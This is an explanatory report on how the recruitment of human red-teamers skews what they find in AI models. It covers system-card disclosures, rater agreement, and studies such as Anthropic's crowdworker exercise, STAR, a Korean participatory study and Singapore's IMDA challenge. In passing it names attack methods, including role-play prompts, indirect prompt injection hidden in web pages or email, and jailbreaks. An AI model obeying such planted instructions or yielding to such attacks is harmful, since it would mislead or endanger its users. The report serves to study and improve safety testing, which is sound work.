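The seniors who join may not be typical of all seniors, because secrecy and modest pay can put off specialists who have no strong feelings about AI. Suppose all seniors would give an average rating of 4, but the 20 worried enough to join average 8. If juniors average 6 whether or not they join, the correct answer is 5. The panel's unweighted average is 6.4 and its weighted average is 7, so reweighting increases the error. Weighting by age, country or job title can correct an imbalance between groups, but not self-selection within them.

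Reweighting does not help find faults. It cannot reveal a jailbreak that every tester missed, and a developer can fix a jailbreak that only one tester found without giving that result more weight.

An average has the same problem when a group has no members on the panel. If no senior virologist takes part, the developer has no senior ratings to multiply. It could assume that seniors would agree with the juniors, or ask the juniors to guess, but either way the seniors' half of the result would be an assumption.

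A quota can't help either if nobody from the group is willing or allowed to join. The developer might compensate by hiring many more people from other groups, as long as they have some chance of finding the fault. Five hundred testers without Hausa would miss the mixed-language fault only 0.7% of the time. But if the fault is an insult that only a Hausa speaker would recognize, even 5,000 testers without Hausa would miss it.

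### What system cards disclose about testers

These calculations require figures from every stage of recruitment. The last column of this table shows what OpenAI published in its 2024 GPT-4o system card, which describes the testers in unusual detail.

| Stage | Figures a reader needs | What they would show | GPT-4o system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | People contacted and the size of the field, by specialty and country | Which groups never heard about the work | No |
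| Applied | Applicants and refusals | How strong self-selection might be | No |
| Admitted | Acceptances and rejections, by reason | Whom the vetting removed | No |
| Invited | People invited, and how many had tested before | Whether the developer keeps using the same people | No |
| Active | Testers in each group and their hours | The chance of missing a fault | Total testers and numbers in each phase, but no hours |
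| Reporting | Reports of each fault, including repeats | The Good–Turing estimate | No |

Without a breakdown of the testers by field, country or language, a reader can tell that the team was large but can't calculate its chance of missing a fault that only one group would notice.

More recent system cards give precise figures for automated testing. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of specialized chip time to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The GPT-6 Astra card plots how often the model withstands every attack as automated attackers get more attempts. Neither passage gives comparable figures for human testers. A similar chart for people could plot the number of distinct faults found against the hours each group worked.

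Anthropic's summaries are similar. The Claude Fable 5 card mentions internal and external red-teaming of Anthropic's cyber safeguards, and the Fable 5.1 card names METR as an outside tester of the model's ability to automate AI research. Neither passage says how many individual testers took part.

Independent assessors have not always required such counts. Stanford CRFM has an indicator for statistics on everyone a developer contracts to evaluate risks, including individual contractors and researchers. It gave OpenAI credit on that indicator for o3 because the company had named the American and British government institutes. It gave no credit on a separate indicator because OpenAI had not disclosed the terms of outside evaluations or any payments.

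In 2024, Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises and found no standard for reporting them. The developers usually disclosed costs such as hourly pay for crowdworkers but not for specialists. The researchers proposed a list of questions for future exercises, including why the organizers included or excluded people, how expertise was distributed across the team, and what blind spots the team's composition might create. A developer could answer the last question by listing the relevant groups that had no testers.

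Anthropic published figures for its 2024 bounty, so publishing more is clearly possible. But the data has to exist first, and Chouldechova and colleagues warn that mistakes in red-teaming measurements are often impossible to correct later without detailed records of the results.

A developer might reasonably object that publishing a detailed breakdown would help attackers. If a system card revealed that nobody had tested a model in Hausa, an attacker could try Hausa first. The developer could instead give the full figures to an independent auditor before release and publish them after testing the neglected languages.

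## What studies of red teamers have measured

An unrepresentative group of testers can still produce representative findings if the traits that set the group apart don't affect what it finds. Most published studies only describe who the testers were, so they can't show whether recruitment changed the findings. A few compare what different kinds of people found, or how they judged a model's answers.

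### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic's early red-teaming exercise with crowdworkers is still one of the best documented, although the models it tested are long out of date. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. Each worker talked to an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At every turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies. After each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

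Only 115 of the 324 red teamers completed a demographic survey. About two-thirds of them had at least a college degree, twice the national share. None was under 25, and only one identified as Hispanic, Latino or Spanish. The pool was therefore probably skewed, though the 209 people who didn't answer may have been different. Anthropic collected the data anonymously, so the researchers couldn't link anyone's background to their attacks or test whether graduates, for example, chose different subjects.

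About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, or about 620 each, compared with about 28 each for everyone else. Even a survey of all 324 workers would have revealed little about who did most of the testing, because the answers of the busiest 50 would have been mixed with everyone else's.

The pay encouraged some workers to repeat themselves. Anthropic paid people on Mechanical Turk $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, regardless of how much thought went into them. Some asked for an insulting word that began with a particular letter and described a particular group, then changed the letter or the group and asked again. They could produce dozens of attacks this way without considering whether any were useful.

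Ganguli and colleagues checked whether their very uneven pool of workers had skewed their main result, a comparison of how well different models resisted attack. They repeated the analysis while controlling for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill, and the result hardly changed.

The crowdworkers never tried to get the models to write malicious code, even though the models' training data included computer programs. Their dataset also has no attacks that ask a model to play a malevolent character, which Anthropic's staff found could produce harmful replies. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that experts might have tried the code attacks. But the instructions didn't mention code, so either the choice of people or what Anthropic told them could explain why those attacks were missing.

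People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks on the same scale as the original attacker. Agreement was 0.32 as measured by Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means raters agree as often as expected by chance and 1 means they always agree. If raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.32 would mean they agreed 66% of the time.

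Agreement between raters (kappa) rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also excluded the attacker's own rating. Some of the disagreement was therefore about degree, and some came from attackers rating their own attacks differently than others did. Workers reported success in about 35% of attacks, but other judges might have reported a noticeably different rate.

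### Matching testers to the people a harm targets

Google DeepMind's *STAR* study tested whether a red teamer's identity matters. In January 2024, 225 people attacked a proprietary model in 8,360 conversations. Some of their tasks were to make it produce hate speech or stereotypes about people of a particular race, gender or combination of the two. Members of the targeted group carried out half of these attacks, and outsiders the other half.

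The researchers found no significant difference in success between group members and outsiders, even though members have heard the insults and know the stereotypes. Everyone received detailed instructions, including which rule to make the model break and how aggressively to attack, which may have made personal experience matter less. Members and outsiders may also have found different stereotypes, which a comparison of success rates would miss.

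Identity made more difference to how people judged the conversations. The researchers asked raters from inside and outside the targeted group whether the model had broken its rules.

| Rule | Outsiders who thought the model broke it | Group members who thought so |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 41% | 50% |
| Stereotypes | 41% | 44% |

Only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant. For the two rules combined, the paper's text gives an outsider rate of 30%, while its table gives 39%. Neither fits well with a rate of 41% for each rule, so the separate figures are safer to use.

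In the Korean experiment, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, members and outsiders also rated mostly different conversations. Only 17% were rated by both groups, so some of the nine-point gap could reflect differences between the conversations. The paper nevertheless describes the comparison as showing that members rated the same conversation as more harmful.

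The raters' written explanations suggest that some of the gap is real. Members more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the model did not address a user's prejudiced remark. A developer that used only outsiders might therefore record less hate speech and train its model to avoid the wrong things. This is some of the clearest evidence that the choice of people can skew a finding, although it concerns who judges the attacks more than who makes them.

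*STAR* also compared the subjects of its conversations with those in Anthropic's dataset, in conversations from the DEF CON hacker convention, and in real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. The percentages below come from its counts for five of the 20 subjects.

| Subject | Anthropic's crowdworkers | DEF CON visitors | STAR testers | Users' complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
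| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Passwords and account security | Under 1% | 12% | Under 1% | 3% |
| Gender and racial bias, especially about women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | Under 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | Under 1% | Under 1% | 0% | 13% |

Users complained most often about ordinary advice, which all three red teams almost ignored. The three teams also differed greatly from one another. But they had different instructions and attacked different models, and the STAR testers couldn't upload files as an ordinary user might. The table shows that what red teams look for can be very different from what bothers users, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from recruitment.

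### What the Korean experiment adds

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, published in April 2026, studied red teaming done only by members of the stereotyped group. The 20 participants, all from universities outside Seoul, had 45 minutes to draw out prejudice against their own group. They made 82 attacks and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 too ambiguous to classify.

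Many participants drew on their own lives. One had worked as a private tutor and heard that parents in a competitive neighborhood wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. He asked the model to imagine a parent interviewing a tutor like him and then talking about the tutor to a friend. A participant from a prestigious university might never have thought of this scenario.

No graduates of Seoul universities took part, so the experiment can't show whether they would have found less. Participants who were better at detecting bias tended to report more successes (correlation 0.49). But they judged their own attacks, so the more sensitive ones may simply have counted more replies as prejudiced.

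Role-play was the most common technique, appearing in 37 of the 82 attacks. Anthropic's crowdworkers had missed this kind of attack, but the Korean researchers had included it in a set of optional templates. The templates may therefore have made up for a lack of experience in attacking models.

Participants' distress and negative feelings both rose between questionnaires before and after the task, by about one standard deviation of the individual changes, but their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support, including one whose heart pounded and who began to accept the insults instead of contesting them. Even so, 14 of the 20 wanted more time to continue the task.

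### Language and place

False stories differ from place to place, even within the same language. Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Anecdoctoring*, collected 9,815 articles by fact-checkers in the United States and India, written in English, Spanish and Hindi. They used software to sort all the false claims together into groups of related stories. In 95% of the groups, most claims came from a single language and country. English-language stories from India were clearly separate from those from the United States.

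The researchers then turned 501 of these groups into instructions for writing misleading tweets and tried them on four models. Several models complied more than 80% of the time in every language and place. The two Llama models' results varied more, and Spanish attacks on them failed more often than English ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

A team of Americans might therefore never think of the stories that circulate in India, yet still discover that a model writes disinformation on request. Their choice of stories would hide the problem only if the model refused to write American stories but not Indian ones. Cuevas and colleagues generated the attacks automatically, so they didn't compare human teams. Their results show how a tester's location could affect what a red team tries, but not that it has affected a developer's conclusions.

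In its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, describes testing models for cultural bias with 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology. The experts worked once in English and once in a regional language, acting as ordinary users rather than attackers. Of the answers that trained annotators accepted as biased, 69% were in regional languages.

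IMDA warns that the testers' command of the languages influenced this figure, so it may not mean that models are less safe in Thai or Hindi than in English. The figure is also a share of the successes, so it depends on how many prompts people tried in each language. If the testers had tried twice as many prompts in regional languages as in English, those languages would have accounted for 67% of the successes even if the models were equally biased in both.

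A developer that can't recruit people from a particular background might try to imitate their perspective. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) presents a tool that lets a person describe an imaginary attacker and then rewrites prompts as that attacker might. The tool led participants to try attacks they would not have thought of alone, which supports the idea that perspective affects what red teams look for. But an imagined Nigerian fraudster may reflect only what the tester and the AI model already believe about Nigerian fraudsters, which is a poor substitute for the knowledge of someone who knows how the frauds work.

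### Experts and novices

Few researchers have compared how well experts and novices attack a model under the same conditions. The closest experiments come from cybersecurity, where people used AI to attack other systems.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compares players' scores in a capture-the-flag contest, in which people solve hacking puzzles, with their self-reported expertise. Of the players who reported no expertise in AI or such contests, 85% completed one challenge or none. Of those who reported knowing a lot about AI but little about contests, 91% completed several.

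Experience in earlier contests was a poor predictor of who the top players would be. Eight of the top ten had attended no more than two contests, and four of those eight were at their first. A recruiter who required a long contest record would have rejected most of them. Asking about relevant knowledge instead might have kept them. Finding a model's faults requires some different skills, so the result is only weak evidence about how to choose red teamers.

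*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a more controlled study of 62 Meta employees, half experts in offensive security and half technical staff without that background. Each person worked for an hour with a search engine, then for another hour with a search engine and Llama 3. The study was designed to measure uplift, so it can't show which group would find more faults in Llama itself. Because the hour with the model always came second, people may also have improved through practice.

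Of the 141 employees who volunteered for the study, 97 were eligible, 85 received an appointment and 62 finished. Volunteers had to be able to use a Linux terminal to be eligible, so the study's "novices" knew far more about computers than most of the public. A developer that used such people to test what a beginner could do with its model might overestimate the danger.

Large public contests attract people of varied skill, but a few of them can still dominate the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that an AI agent will read. A small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence, much as in Anthropic's exercise four years earlier.

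The researchers found no clear relation between how often attacks on a model succeeded and how many different people attacked it. They took this as a sign that differences in success rates reflected the models themselves. But most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, a range too narrow to test the relation well. The same people could also attack every model. If they had all overlooked a technique, every model would have looked safer than it was, and counting the attackers could not have revealed this.

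### When experts judge the same answers

A developer's choice of experts can affect the verdict on its model, because qualified experts don't always agree. How much they agree seems to depend heavily on what they are judging.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to people describing mental health problems. The psychiatrists had similar training and used the same guide, which covered eight aspects of each answer. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers and not from the raters, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually consider 0.40 the minimum.

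The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage. The disagreement was also consistent. On some aspects, two psychiatrists' average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and a third gave more weight to the person's culture.

Suppose a developer averages three psychiatrists' scores, then replaces one psychiatrist with a colleague who scores 1.69 points higher. The average rises by about 0.56 points, although the model hasn't changed. The study by Jafari and colleagues shows that two equally qualified panels could reach different conclusions. It doesn't show that any real panel is skewed, because three participants are too few to tell how common each outlook is among psychiatrists.

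Experts in chemical and biological safety agreed much more closely in *FUSE* (2026), a study of dangerous capabilities. Three of them independently scored 50 transcripts for how well the model resisted attack and 50 answers for harmfulness, without knowing which model had produced each one. One expert was consistently stricter and never used the top of the harmfulness scale, but the three experts' scores were still close.

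| Source | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Whether an attack had succeeded | Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 |
| *STAR* | Whether the model had broken a rule | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Answers about mental health | Intraclass correlation of 0.09 to 0.30 |
| *FUSE* | Resistance to attack, and harmful answers | Intraclass correlation of 0.91 and 0.85 |
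| Cuevas and colleagues | Disinformation about the US and India | Fleiss's kappa of 0.96 and 0.65 |

A higher number means closer agreement on all of these measures, but the numbers aren't interchangeable. An intraclass correlation depends on how much the answers vary in quality as well as on how closely the experts agree. Experts whose scores differ by five points can have a high correlation if they score some answers near 0 and others near 100, but a low one if all the answers are of similar quality. This may explain some of the gap between the psychiatrists and the chemical and biological experts.

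The subject doesn't fully explain the psychiatrists' disagreement either. The clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) also judged how safely AI handled suicide risk, but they were generally consistent with one another. They rated simulated conversations using a guide written for that risk, while the psychiatrists rated single replies. More context or a more specific guide may have helped the clinicians agree.

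For the Indian sample in the table, two people and an AI judge rated the disinformation. Most of the disagreement came from one person who was more cautious about calling an attack successful. When the researchers lowered the score that counted as success from 4 to 3, kappa rose to 0.985. The raters had largely seen the same thing in the outputs but differed over what counted as success. A developer can reduce such disagreement by agreeing on that threshold with raters in advance, but this would not have resolved the disagreement among the psychiatrists.

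The good agreement in *FUSE* is reassuring for developers that ask biologists how harmful an answer is. But experts probing a model often have to judge how much it would help a novice, which is harder. They have to imagine what a beginner would misunderstand, and they could disagree about that even if they agree about the biology.

### What OpenAI admitted about GPT-4

OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its way of finding GPT-4's testers had probably favored risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

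OpenAI's staff were well placed to know, since they had approached the testers and read their reports. The company also had little reason to invent a statement that reflects poorly on its own work. But the statement is a judgment rather than a measurement, because OpenAI had no second group of testers to compare with the first. Without one, it couldn't count the risks its team had missed or know whether other people would have found them.

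OpenAI also based its choice of subjects partly on problems in earlier models and partly on growing user interest. Some of the emphasis on academic and industry concerns could therefore have arisen before OpenAI approached anyone. A team of nurses and shop assistants given the same subjects might have produced similar findings.

Interviews make OpenAI's judgment more plausible. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or evaluate collections of red-teaming prompts. The interviewees' academic backgrounds shaped whether they saw red teaming as open exploration or as sorting a model's answers into categories. Someone who sees it as sorting may be less likely to look for a harm that has no category yet. But the researchers didn't have people from different backgrounds test the same model, so they couldn't measure how background affected what people found.

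### The missing experiment

A developer could measure the effect of recruitment by assembling four teams through its expert network, four through a labelling platform and four by inviting randomly chosen members of professional societies. Every team would receive the same model, instructions and number of hours. A separate panel would judge the reports without knowing who wrote them.

The developer would need several teams from each source, because even two teams from the same source will find different faults. If any two network teams share about 40% of their findings, and a network team and a platform team also share about 40%, the choice of source would seem to make little difference. If a network team and a platform team shared only 10%, the two sources would be supplying people who find different faults.

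Studies comparing red teamers need to give them all the same instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (November 2026) tested instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's and the Korean one, rewritten to describe various harms in more or less detail. The same AI model used each version to attack five other models, making 22,500 attacks in total. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they defined harm explicitly. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both worked better than those in between.

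The attacker was always the same, so recruitment did not cause these differences. A researcher who compared Anthropic's crowdworkers with a panel of experts, and gave each group different instructions, could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a difference between the people. Humans may respond to instructions differently from an AI model, but there is no obvious reason to expect instructions to affect them less.

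IMDA's challenge is the closest to the missing experiment. A month after the 54 experts met in Singapore, 308 people from seven countries took part online. IMDA lists the same four models for the whole challenge, and trained annotators checked both groups' submissions.

| | Experts in person | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54 | 308 |
| Submissions | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Accepted | 1,335 | 1,887 |
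| Share accepted | 60% | 61% |
| Accepted per person | About 25 | About 6 |

The annotators accepted almost the same share of submissions from each group, so the experts' submissions were no more reliable than the online participants'. The experts produced about four times as many accepted submissions per person, but the difference may have little to do with ability. The experts had traveled to Singapore for the event, attended workshops and helped write the list of biases that everyone was looking for. The online participants could log in at any time over 12 days, and some may have stayed only a few minutes.

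The two groups also came from different sets of countries, and the online challenge added Tamil. The share accepted covers only the answers people chose to submit, so it doesn't measure how many biased answers each group overlooked. It's also unclear from the totals whether the two groups found the same biases. If IMDA repeats the challenge, it could recruit both groups from the same countries and give them the same training and hours. It could then count how many kinds of bias were found only by the experts and how many only by the online participants.
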